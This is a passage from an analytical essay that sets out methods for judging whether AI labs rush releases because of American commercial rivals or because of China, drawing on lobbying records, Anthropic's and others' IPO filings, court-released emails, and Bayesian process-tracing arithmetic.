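A company may change its position because it has learned something. R1 showed that a Chinese lab could come close to the American frontier, so a company could sincerely consider a rule acceptable in 2023 and reckless in 2025. On this view, the new security reasons were a sensible response to new facts, and it would be unfair to treat them as a disguise for commercial interests.

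The dates answer part of this objection. R1 may have made these arguments more urgent, but OpenAI was making them before its release. In August 2024 OpenAI cited national security when it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of powerful models. In December, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China in AI* (Pringle, 2024) described Altman as a supporter of Trump's effort to beat China. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, published on 13 January 2025, a week before R1, warned that investment might otherwise go to projects that China backed. OpenAI wrote in its March 2025 submission that its proposals came from this blueprint, with updates on copyright.

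For requests that did change after R1, the best comparison is with people who saw the same news but had less to gain, such as university researchers, security specialists without industry funding, and companies that use AI but do not build it. If R1 was a good reason to loosen the rules, some of them should also have shifted toward looser rules, as the labs did.

Suppose that 40% of the labs' requests about regulation in 2023 were for lighter rules, and that this rose to 80% after R1. Among the comparison group, the share rose from 20% to 45%. These figures are invented. The extra change among the labs would be

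$$(80-40)-(45-20)=15\ \text{points}.$$

The 25-point change shared by both groups could be an honest response to R1 or an adjustment to the Trump administration. The remaining 15 points would need another explanation, such as the labs' commercial interests. This 15-point estimate would be too low if the comparison group had copied the labs' arguments, and too high if the labs understood R1 better than everyone else did.

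The researcher should also look at requests that cost the labs money. A closer Chinese rival is a reason to want less regulation, but also stricter protection of model weights, tighter rules on customers and more testing of dangerous capabilities. A lab that saw R1 as a serious threat to the country should have become more willing to pay for some of these measures. If it asked only for changes that saved it money, R1 was probably not the reason for its requests.

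Sacks initially said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. Amodei thought it made export controls more important, while OpenAI cited it in support of lighter regulation and the use of copyrighted data. All three used R1 to support policies they already favoured. If a lab had reversed a profitable lobbying request because of R1, that would be much better evidence that the release had changed its views.

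## What companies tell investors, policymakers and their own staff

AI companies' lobbyists write for officials, who have their own reasons to care about China, but the companies also have to explain themselves to investors and staff. A company that names American competitors to investors and China to senators may be revealing whether it worries more about losing to those competitors or to China, or the two audiences may have asked it different questions.

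### What each audience can punish

An American company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the filing misstates an important fact or omits one they needed to avoid being misled, even if they can't prove that the company meant to deceive them. A deliberate falsehood can also be a crime. The standard warning on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to a different "criminal offense", which is claiming that a regulator has approved the shares or checked the prospectus.

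Investors who sue over an earnings call generally have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The law restricts policy advocacy even less. Knowingly lying to a congressional committee can be a crime, but it is hard to prove that a forecast that China would win the AI race was a lie. However, a misleading policy paper from a publicly traded company can also lead to a lawsuit if it affects the share price.

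| Audience | What a company risks by misleading it | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors reading a prospectus** | Lawsuits, even without proof of intent | Too many risks, in cautious legal language |
| **Investors on an earnings call** | Lawsuits if the speaker knew or was reckless | Optimism, and whatever analysts ask about |
| **Legislators at a hearing** | Prosecution for knowingly false statements of fact | Whatever the hearing is about |
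| **Readers of a policy paper** | Mainly its reputation | The reason most likely to persuade the government |
| **Staff** | Their trust, and embarrassment if the message leaks | Rivals whom the staff want to beat |

The law discourages companies from lying to investors about facts, but it does not make them disclose their motives. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. A company's view of which rival matters most is largely an opinion, while its sales, contracts and past losses are facts. A prospectus is therefore better evidence of what a company stands to lose than of what its leaders fear.

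A company also has to describe its competition in a prospectus if investors need that to understand the business, and its lawyers have good reason to list any risk that might later come true. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the whole filing at 335 pages and quotes Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common. A single mention of China in a company's prospectus is therefore almost no evidence about its motives.

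Hearings have the opposite problem, because their subject decides much of what a witness talks about. Chhabra testified for Anthropic in December 2025 before a Senate subcommittee responsible for East Asia, and his statement was called "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership". That subject left him little room to focus on commercial rivals such as OpenAI. Even so, he began by telling the senators that Anthropic had become the fourth most valuable private company in the world.

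### The ExxonMobil precedent

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, compared what the oil company told different audiences. They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like newspaper opinion pieces. They coded each document's position on whether climate change was real and caused by humans, whether it was serious, and whether people could solve it.

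"Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)" found that 80% of the company's internal documents and 83% of its peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused climate change, after allowing for doubts that were reasonable at the time. Only 12% of its newspaper advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. The company therefore told newspaper readers something quite different from what its own scientists wrote.

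ExxonMobil disputed the study and hired Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis, to review it. One of her objections was that Supran and Oreskes had combined documents from Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. A contrast between Exxon's internal research and Mobil's advertisements would not show that either company had contradicted itself. In 2020, Supran and Oreskes added more advertorials, analyzed the companies separately and stood by their conclusion. The same problem could arise with xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, if a researcher compared a statement xAI made before the merger with one SpaceX's rocket business made afterwards.

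Supran and Oreskes also compared documents that addressed the same factual question, and they could check the answers against climate science. Researchers studying AI labs have no comparable independent answer to whether OpenAI or China is the more important rival. If a lab describes OpenAI as a rival to investors and China as a rival to senators, both statements can be true, so comparing them can show what the lab emphasises but seldom that it has deceived anyone.

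A mismatch between a company's documents does not by itself prove deception. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, alleging that it told investors it used one estimate of future carbon costs in its planning but used a lower one internally. The company replied that the two figures served different purposes. In 2019 the judge ruled that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors.

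### Pairing and coding the statements

To compare audiences fairly, a researcher should pair statements that the same company made about the same decision within about three months of each other. If a company tells investors in May why it is building a data centre and tells Congress in June why the country needs it, the facts will have changed little in between, so most of the difference between the statements probably comes from the audience or the question. A general earnings call and a paper about China would make a worse pair, because only the paper is about China.

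The researcher should choose the pairs from a list of dates and topics before reading the documents closely. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the most embarrassing ones. For every passage about competition, the coder then records four things:

- the rivals that the company names, with their nationality
- the loss it fears, such as revenue, national power, safety or staff
- what it says it will do, or wants someone else to do
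- whether it chose the topic or was answering a question

A single passage can mention both commercial and geopolitical losses. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic explained why it had stopped serving Chinese-controlled businesses. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), the company said that such businesses could use its models to serve hostile armies and intelligence services, and "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. A coder should record both national power and revenue for this announcement, because Anthropic gave both reasons together.

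A second coder should classify the same passages independently, preferably with company names removed. Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder labels 70% of passages commercial and they agree on 85% of all passages. By chance they would agree on $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ of them, so kappa is $(0.85-0.58)/0.42\approx0.64$. Many content analysts want about 0.8, so a researcher who gets 0.64 should probably clarify the categories before drawing conclusions from small differences.

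Lawyers may repeat the same warning about Chinese hackers in a summary, a section on security and a section on regulation, so counting each distinct risk once is better than counting how often the word "China" appears.

### Rivals in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, about four months after submitting a confidential draft. In press coverage of the filing, the most clearly described competitors are Anthropic's own suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and warned investors that major cloud providers also sell competing AI models. These providers could favour their own products on price, placement or access to computing capacity.

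Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* describes OpenAI as Anthropic's most direct competitor, and CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* describes it as the main rival. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they are the journalists' own, so a coder should not record them as something Anthropic told investors.

Anthropic also described competitive risks that could come from rivals in any country. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes its warning that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". Anthropic added that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. The article illustrates the first risk with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but the reporter chose the Chinese example, not Anthropic.

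The filing also gives a commercial reason for Anthropic to keep releasing models quickly. Over 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company said that each new version of Claude had increased sales. If Anthropic waited six months to release a new model, it would lose less than 80% of its revenue, because many customers would keep using the older models, but some would move to a competitor with a better one. Customers would want new models just as much if no Chinese lab existed.

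Anthropic's finances add to the pressure. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), an amendment of 2 November put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion. Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no immediate danger, but it had planned for much more growth.

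Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 145% the quarter before, TechCentral.ie reports. The commentator Thezvi thinks the slowdown came partly from Anthropic's weaker position against OpenAI, whose Astra model had impressed users while some customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases. He also mentions seasonal demand. If he is right about the competition, a domestic rival slowed Anthropic's growth within one quarter.

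He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI do more of the work of building better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Anthropic therefore presented self-improving AI to investors as a commercial necessity. The same technology is at the centre of the geopolitical argument for racing.

Thezvi interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also mentioned its training delay in the S-1, which somewhat qualifies that reading. He thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the S-1 may make Anthropic look more commercial than it is.

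Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, and as a public benefit corporation the company must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its leaders could give up revenue without outside shareholders voting them down, so the financial pressure in the S-1, though real, does not by itself show how they respond to it.

### Where China appears in the filing

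*The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reviews the China-related risks in Anthropic's S-1. Anthropic warned that stricter AI rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions develop and sell products faster. It described discovering in September 2025 that a hacking group had used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and said it had "high confidence" that the group had Chinese state support. It also warned that a blockade or war around Taiwan could disrupt supplies of advanced chips for years.

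Anthropic also told investors that US policy towards China and other foreign powers was a risk, because new rules might stop it from serving customers with Chinese connections and shrink its market. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 already limits the data it may share with business partners, employees and investors connected to China. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access to them until the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warned that similar restrictions could return and last longer.

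Counting references to China in these risks would be misleading. Some of the risks concern Chinese conduct, while others concern the US government's response to China, which would damage Anthropic's business even if its leaders thought the government was wrong. Any company that depended on Taiwan's chip factories would include the Taiwan risk in its prospectus.

Anthropic's statements for policymakers cover many of the same subjects. Its main paper, *2028*, came out in May 2026, the week Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*, the paper warned that letting China catch up could lead to AI-powered mass surveillance and make it harder to keep AI safe. The table compares *2028* and the September 2025 announcement with CTB with Zhou Zhou's account of the S-1.

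| Subject | Loss that Anthropic described to investors | Loss that it described to policymakers or the public |
|---|---|---|
| **AI rules in the West** | Competitors elsewhere develop and sell products faster | Governments may hesitate to tighten rules if Chinese labs are close |
| **Chip export controls** | Computing power may cost more or come on worse terms | Loose controls would let China catch up |
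| **Chinese-controlled customers** | Further government restrictions would shrink the market | Anthropic's models could help hostile armies and spies |
| **Distillation of its models** | Competitors could offer cheaper products | Chinese labs could catch up |
| **Cyberattacks using AI** | Regulators could act, and customers could lose trust | China could attack American infrastructure |

Anthropic usually told investors about harm to its business and policymakers about harm to the country. But it also told investors that distillation could raise national security concerns and produce models without Anthropic's safety controls. It had told the public in September 2025 that Chinese businesses could use its models to compete with American companies.

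Chip export controls are the most useful subject in the table, because Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that the controls could hurt its business while it was asking the government to strengthen them. A company that wanted the controls only for profit would have expected to gain from them. But lawyers list possible losses whether or not they expect them, and Anthropic might still have expected to get more computing power if less went to China. The S-1 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's support for the controls was sincere.

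CNA reports that Anthropic also told investors its public positions on AI policy could bring "political backlash". The Pentagon had already barred the company as a supplier in a dispute over military uses. The disclosure suggests that Anthropic did not choose all its public positions to please the government. However, the dispute was about limits on the American military, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic fears China.

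The dispute may have given Anthropic a reason to talk more about China, since a company accused of being unhelpful to the military might well want to advertise its opposition to Chinese labs. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon the same day, and that many in China saw the accusation as hypocritical politics. But an investigation of three companies must have begun well before that day, so the meeting could at most have affected when and how Anthropic published its findings.

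### Improving the comparison

The public S-1 came out in October, more than five months after *2028*, which is too long a gap for a close comparison in an industry that changes this quickly. Anthropic submitted the confidential draft in June, within weeks of the paper. Companies must make such drafts public before they start marketing the shares, so researchers can compare the draft with both *2028* and the public S-1. If Anthropic added Chinese competitors to its risk factors after Kimi K3 came out in July, that change would be more informative than either version of the filing alone.

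The SEC also publishes its staff's letters questioning a registration statement and the company's replies, no sooner than 20 business days after the statement takes effect. These letters can show whether a company named a competitor voluntarily or only after the staff asked for more detail.

Later amendments also need checking. Anthropic added its third-quarter results on 2 November. According to ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026), a further filing on 10 November set the price range. Neither addition concerns rivals. A researcher who treated the three versions as separate statements would count most of the risks three times.

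The accounts could also help to check an Anthropic executive's estimate that its ban on Chinese-controlled customers would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer working in China, thought the immediate effect might be modest because many of the affected companies already preferred Chinese models. Sales by region before and after the September 2025 ban would help to settle this, though a company can record a sale to a Chinese-owned subsidiary under Singapore or Ireland.

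### Listed companies and the two races

In January 2025, Microsoft emphasised different things when discussing its AI spending in a public essay and with investors. On 3 January its president, Brad Smith, published the essay, which covered the company's plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. He called for government policies to help American AI companies sell abroad, and warned that China was offering developing countries subsidised chips and local data centres. When executives discussed the same spending with investors on 29 January, they talked mostly about customer demand, which exceeded the company's capacity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, praised DeepSeek's innovations and said that falling prices would lead people to use more AI.

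DeepSeek's sudden success came between the two statements, so the facts were not quite the same, but that should have made Microsoft talk about China more in the later one. Instead, its chief executive told investors that a Chinese breakthrough was good for demand. Microsoft may have believed both accounts, since China could threaten its foreign sales while cheaper AI increased total demand.

Microsoft had also named its AI competitors in its annual report of July 2024. The list included Amazon, Google, Anthropic, Meta and open-source products in general, but no Chinese lab. It also included OpenAI, even though Microsoft was a major investor in it. The lack of Chinese labs on the list is weak evidence about later years, because the report came out six months before R1.

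Meta, which held its earnings call on the same day as Microsoft, is an exception. Zuckerberg told investors that the world would probably adopt one open-source standard for AI, and that an American standard was important for America's national advantage. He was making the security argument to an audience expected to care about profit. He may have believed it, or he may have been reassuring investors that DeepSeek had not made Meta's heavy spending pointless. He may also have been addressing officials, who can listen to earnings calls, while the new administration was deciding its AI policy.

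When SpaceX went public in June 2026, xAI became part of a listed company too. SpaceX's prospectus is harder to code than Anthropic's because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. China competes with the United States in space, so a warning about Chinese rivals may not be about AI. The researcher should code only the passages about AI models and computing.

SpaceX also earns money from Anthropic, a domestic rival of xAI. According to CNA, Anthropic has committed to paying SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity. A company concerned only with winning the race between models might have kept that capacity for itself. SpaceX evidently thinks the revenue is worth helping a competitor. That fits a commercial motive, but it would also fit a wish to keep American labs as a group ahead.

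The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, where the law also makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus. Zhipu told investors that it was on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. The geopolitical race had become a direct business risk for the company. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, so it had a commercial reason to compete with American labs for users, regardless of what the Chinese government wanted.

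Market-share tables in Hong Kong prospectuses often identify competitors only by labels such as "Company A". A coder should not guess which company is meant, even if journalists have. Chinese companies may also want to appear independent of the state to foreign investors and helpful to it at home, so comparing their prospectuses with their statements to Chinese officials would be as worthwhile as the same comparison for American companies. Private meetings with officials leave few public records in either country.

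### Emails and messages released by courts

Lawsuits sometimes reveal what executives wrote when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. Elon Musk and OpenAI published many emails from the lab's early years during their litigation. The most prominent rival in the best-known emails is Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Musk wrote in early 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress and that its victory would be very bad news. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, wrote that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship with AGI. They also worried that Musk's proposed control of OpenAI would let him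 do the same.

These emails are good evidence that a domestic rival mattered to OpenAI's founders before the lab had a product to sell. They are weaker evidence of a commercial motive. The founders said they feared that one company or person would control AGI, which is different from fearing a loss of revenue or American power. By December 2018, competing with Google had also become a question of who could raise more capital, and Musk told them that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year to stay relevant.

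In July 2017 Musk also emailed Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about the AI plan Beijing had just announced. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason for the lab to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit for the rest of the year, start a for-profit business in 2018 and eventually become a government project.

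This exchange comes from the same year as Altman's warning to intelligence officials. It suggests that the founders also talked about China when they were not asking an official for money, which makes it less likely that the warning was only a sales pitch. But Musk called China "another" reason, and the founders were already considering how to raise more money. They also feared theft, which is different from believing that China had started a crash programme.

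In an October 2025 deposition in the case, Sutskever said that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the company's leadership. He said he had opposed the idea. If his account is right, at least some directors were willing to consider handing control to a domestic rival, which neither commercial nor geopolitical competition explains well. Directors who cared mainly about winning customers would have been unlikely to consider it, though the board was then in charge of a non-profit and dealing with a crisis.

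Meta's internal messages became public through Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit by authors over the books Meta used to train its models. In October 2023 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, wrote that the company's goal had to be GPT-4. Meta was about to receive 64,000 AI chips, he wrote, and needed to learn how to build a frontier model and "win this race". He clearly meant a race against other companies, and he dismissed one of them, the French lab Mistral, as a minor opponent.

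Another Meta employee argued in an internal email that LibGen, a large collection of pirated books, was essential for matching the best models, and added that OpenAI and Mistral were said to be using it too. This evidence is unusually useful because the employee linked named rivals to a specific, legally risky decision. But even without competition, Meta might have used the books to build a better model for its own products.

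Meta has no public statement from around the same time to compare with those messages. It cited competition with China when it opened its Llama models to American national security agencies in November 2024, over a year later. By then Chinese models had improved and Meta's plans had changed, which might explain any difference between the messages and the statement.

The documents released through court cases are also a biased sample. Musk chose emails that made OpenAI's founders look greedy, OpenAI chose emails that made Musk look eager for control, and the writers suing Meta wanted messages about training data. None of them had much reason to look for worries about China, so the small number of references to China is weak evidence about how often executives discussed it.

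Later records may also be less candid. Executives know that courts can order them to hand over emails, and several American judges have criticised Google for letting employees' chat messages disappear when it should have kept them. Researchers should check every exhibit in a case, including routine ones that journalists ignored, and record how the lawyers selected them. Messages about a launch date or a training budget are the most useful because the people writing them were making a decision rather than explaining it.

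### When different emphasis matters

Companies can reasonably reply that they have nothing to hide when they tell investors and senators different things. Investors want to know what could reduce the value of their shares, while senators want to know what could harm the country, so the same answer would not serve both. Anthropic can honestly worry both about losing customers to OpenAI and about China's army using AI, but it would make little sense to put the army first in a section on competition for customers.

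This objection is largely right that companies can emphasize different things to different audiences, but that does not excuse inconsistent facts. Investors and policymakers need the same estimates of how far behind China is, how much a new rule would delay a launch, and what that delay would cost. For example, a lab would contradict itself if it told Congress that a six-month testing rule would let China overtake it, then told investors a month later that it expected to stay ahead of every Chinese lab for two years even if the rule passed.

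Anthropic's statements on chips, customers and regulation described above do not contradict each other in this way. They show that the company has commercial reasons to hurry and a political concern about China, but not which of these determines its release dates. A forecast by Anthropic's managers of what the company would lose to each rival by delaying a release would be stronger evidence, if they wrote it before knowing whether they would have to defend it to investors or to Congress.

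## Weighing the indicators together

No lab has published the forecasts or schedules that could settle which rival makes it hurry, so an analyst has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Counting how many pieces of evidence favour each motive would give a launch that came six days after a rival's the same weight as a memo about moving a launch to an earlier date. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem by measuring how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

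Let $D$ be the hypothesis that domestic commercial rivalry is the stronger driver of a lab's haste, and $S$ the hypothesis that state rivalry is. After the analyst sees some evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid S)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing under $D$ and a 20% chance under $S$, the ratio would be 3, and even odds would become 3 to 1. A ratio below 1 shifts the odds towards $S$, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence looks.

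### The four tests of process tracing

Political scientists reason similarly when they use process tracing, the close study of a single case to find out what caused it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four kinds of test, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. A straw in the wind slightly favours one hypothesis. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. A smoking gun strongly supports a hypothesis, but its absence weakens the hypothesis only slightly, because even a true hypothesis often leaves no such evidence. A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others.

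The probabilities in this table are invented to show the differences.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straw in the wind** | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| **Hoop** | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| **Smoking gun** | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| **Doubly decisive** | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

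Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop them because evidence varies in degree rather than in kind. They cite a published example of a smoking gun with probabilities of 20% and 5%, a ratio of only 4. The names are still a useful reminder to ask what missing evidence would mean.

### Where each indicator belongs

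| Indicator | Nearest test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Release dates** | Straw in the wind | Labs launch so often that chance alone could explain the four domestic and four Chinese matches in the count for 2025 and 2026 |
| **Haste without a Chinese rival** | Hoop test for domestic rivalry | A lab driven mainly by domestic rivals should hurry there, as Google did in 2023, but so might a lab that expects a Chinese rival soon |
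| **Stated conditions for slowing down** | Straw in the wind | Most clauses about competitors cover both countries, though Anthropic would accept a longer wait if American law also bound its rivals |
| **Lobbying** | Straw in the wind for profitable requests, smoking gun for a new and costly one | Most requests suited the companies' business both before and after they began citing China |
| **Statements to different audiences** | Straw in the wind | Investors and legislators ask about different losses, so a change of emphasis is likely under either motive |

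None of these indicators is doubly decisive, that is, able both to confirm one motive and to rule out the other. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, notes that such evidence is rarely available in practice. For AI labs, an example might be internal schedules that changed whenever one kind of rival was about to launch but never when the other kind was.

OpenAI's "code red" before GPT-5.2 is the closest to conclusive evidence of domestic rivalry, but it concerns one launch, and OpenAI denied that the code red determined the release date. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is the nearest equivalent for state rivalry, but it was a decision about whom to serve, so it should count for much less in a judgement about speed.

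### A worked example

Suppose an analyst starts at even odds and gives four indicators ratios of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1 in favour of domestic rivalry. These numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real lab. If the indicators are independent, the combined odds are

$$1\times3\times2\times1.5\times1=9,$$

or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. "Independent" means that, under either hypothesis, learning one fact would not change how much the analyst expected the others.

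Now suppose that the factor of 3 came from launch timing and the factor of 2 from haste without a Chinese rival, and that both rested on OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. Using both factors counts that launch twice, so the analyst should keep only the 3. The odds are then $3\times1.5\times1=4.5$ to 1, or 82%.

Evidence can also overlap partially. The general rule is to judge the second fact as if the first were already known:

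$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid D)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid S)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid D)}{P(E_1\mid S)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,D)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,S)}.$$

If the second indicator had a ratio of 1.4 once the analyst knew the first, the odds would be 6.3 to 1.

Fairfield and Charman faced this problem in a study of a Chilean tax reform, when a finance ministry official and the former president gave the same explanation for its success. They treated the two interviews as one piece of evidence because colleagues in government would probably share an explanation whether or not it was correct. Press coverage of AI needs the same treatment. Several outlets wrote about OpenAI's shortened testing, but they were repeating a single Financial Times investigation.

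The starting odds also matter. A reader who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of state rivalry would end at 2.25 to 1 in favour of domestic rivalry if the indicators are independent, but at almost even odds if the first two overlap. Reporting the ratios separately lets readers apply them to their own starting odds.

### Choosing the ratios

Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to imagine a world in which one hypothesis is true, ask how surprising the evidence would be there, and then do the same for the other hypothesis. An analyst should write down the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, with reasons, before calculating the combined odds, to avoid adjusting the probabilities towards a preferred answer.

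With launch dates, arithmetic can help. Take the invented lab that had 12 domestic matches in 20 launches. The chance of a match was 37% if it ignored rivals and about 53% if it deliberately timed a quarter of its launches around them. The result favours deliberate timing by

$$\left(\frac{0.53}{0.37}\right)^{12}\left(\frac{0.47}{0.63}\right)^{8}\approx7.$$

But that ratio of 7 compares a lab that reacts to domestic rivals with one that doesn't, rather than $D$ with $S$. A lab driven mainly by fear of China could still time some launches around Google's. If half of such labs did, along with every lab driven by domestic rivalry, the ratio for $D$ against $S$ would fall to about 1.8.

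How strongly a fact supports an explanation also depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the Chilean case, informants said that earlier attempts at the reform had failed because the right-wing opposition resisted. Fairfield and Charman thought that an appeal to fairness in the 2005 election campaign had changed the opposition's mind. They judged the earlier failures to favour this explanation by 1,000 to 1 over the idea that Chile's consensual institutions were responsible, since those institutions had not changed. They put the odds at only 2 to 1 over the idea that wealthy Chileans had gradually lost interest in the tax break. Similarly, a lab's memo about beating Google is good evidence against state rivalry as a motive, but poor evidence against the possibility that the lab's leaders don't trust Google with powerful AI.

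Some evidence deserves a ratio close to 1. Chinese commentary on Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown is an example. On 16 September, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts' view that the call aimed to contain China. Two days later, *GT Economic Investigates* (Global Times, 2026), in the same newspaper, attributed it to a wish to maintain market dominance. The newspaper belongs to a rival state and had reason to choose unflattering explanations. Still, if either motive explains a statement so easily, the statement does little to show which one was behind it.

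It is also easy to infer too much from what a document omits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, noticed that Amodei's second essay seldom mentions international coordination, and inferred that he thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. That may be right, but the essay proposes American legislation, so Amodei might have written little about agreements with China whatever Anthropic's motives were.

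### Showing the uncertainty

Suppose each of the four ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the combined odds is a factor of $1.5^{\sqrt4}=2.25$. The odds of 9 to 1 then become a range between 4 to 1 and about 20 to 1. If the analyst erred in the same direction on all four, the error could reach $1.5^4\approx5$, and the range would be between about 2 to 1 and 46 to 1. Both ranges are worth publishing, because an analyst with an opinion about AI companies probably does err in one direction.

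Fairfield and Charman suggest expressing ratios in decibels, as ten times the logarithm to base 10, so that analysts can add them up and compare them with the loudness of sounds. One decibel is about the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably judge. Fairfield and Charman reserve about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. The 9 to 1 ratio in the example is 9.5 decibels, well short of that.

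They also warn that numbers may make vague judgements look precise, especially when the evidence conflicts. They think numbers are most useful for locating a disagreement. If two analysts reach opposite conclusions about OpenAI, they can check whether they differed over the code red, the starting odds or something else. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) thinks the book's account of the logic helps even researchers who would rather not assign numbers.

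### When both motives are present

If we compare only $D$ and $S$, we can't distinguish a lab that almost ignores China from one that cares slightly more about Google than about China. For mixed motives, Fairfield and Charman suggest five mutually exclusive hypotheses. In this invented example, all five start with the same probability, and the evidence is still nine times more probable under the hypothesis at one extreme than under the one at the other.

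| What drives the lab's haste | Relative probability of the evidence | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost entirely domestic rivalry** | 9 | 39% |
| **Both, but mostly domestic rivalry** | 7 | 30% |
| **Both about equally** | 4 | 17% |
| **Both, but mostly state rivalry** | 2 | 9% |
| **Almost entirely state rivalry** | 1 | 4% |

The probability that domestic rivalry is the stronger driver is now about 70%, down from 90%, and the probability that it is almost the only driver is below 40%.

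Even five hypotheses do not cover overdetermination, in which either cause would be enough by itself. For example, the invented lab tests for two months if it has either kind of rival and for eight if it has neither. It would hurry in markets without Chinese rivals, so domestic rivalry would pass its hoop test. But it would also hurry in a market where all its rivals were Chinese. An analyst who looked only at markets without Chinese rivals would wrongly conclude that China made no difference.

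The second kind of market is hard to find, because American labs compete with one another almost everywhere. Splitting the six lost months evenly between the two rivalries would mislead anyone choosing a policy, because a truce among American labs would restore none of those months, and neither would an agreement that covered only Chinese labs.

### Sincere belief in a convenient argument

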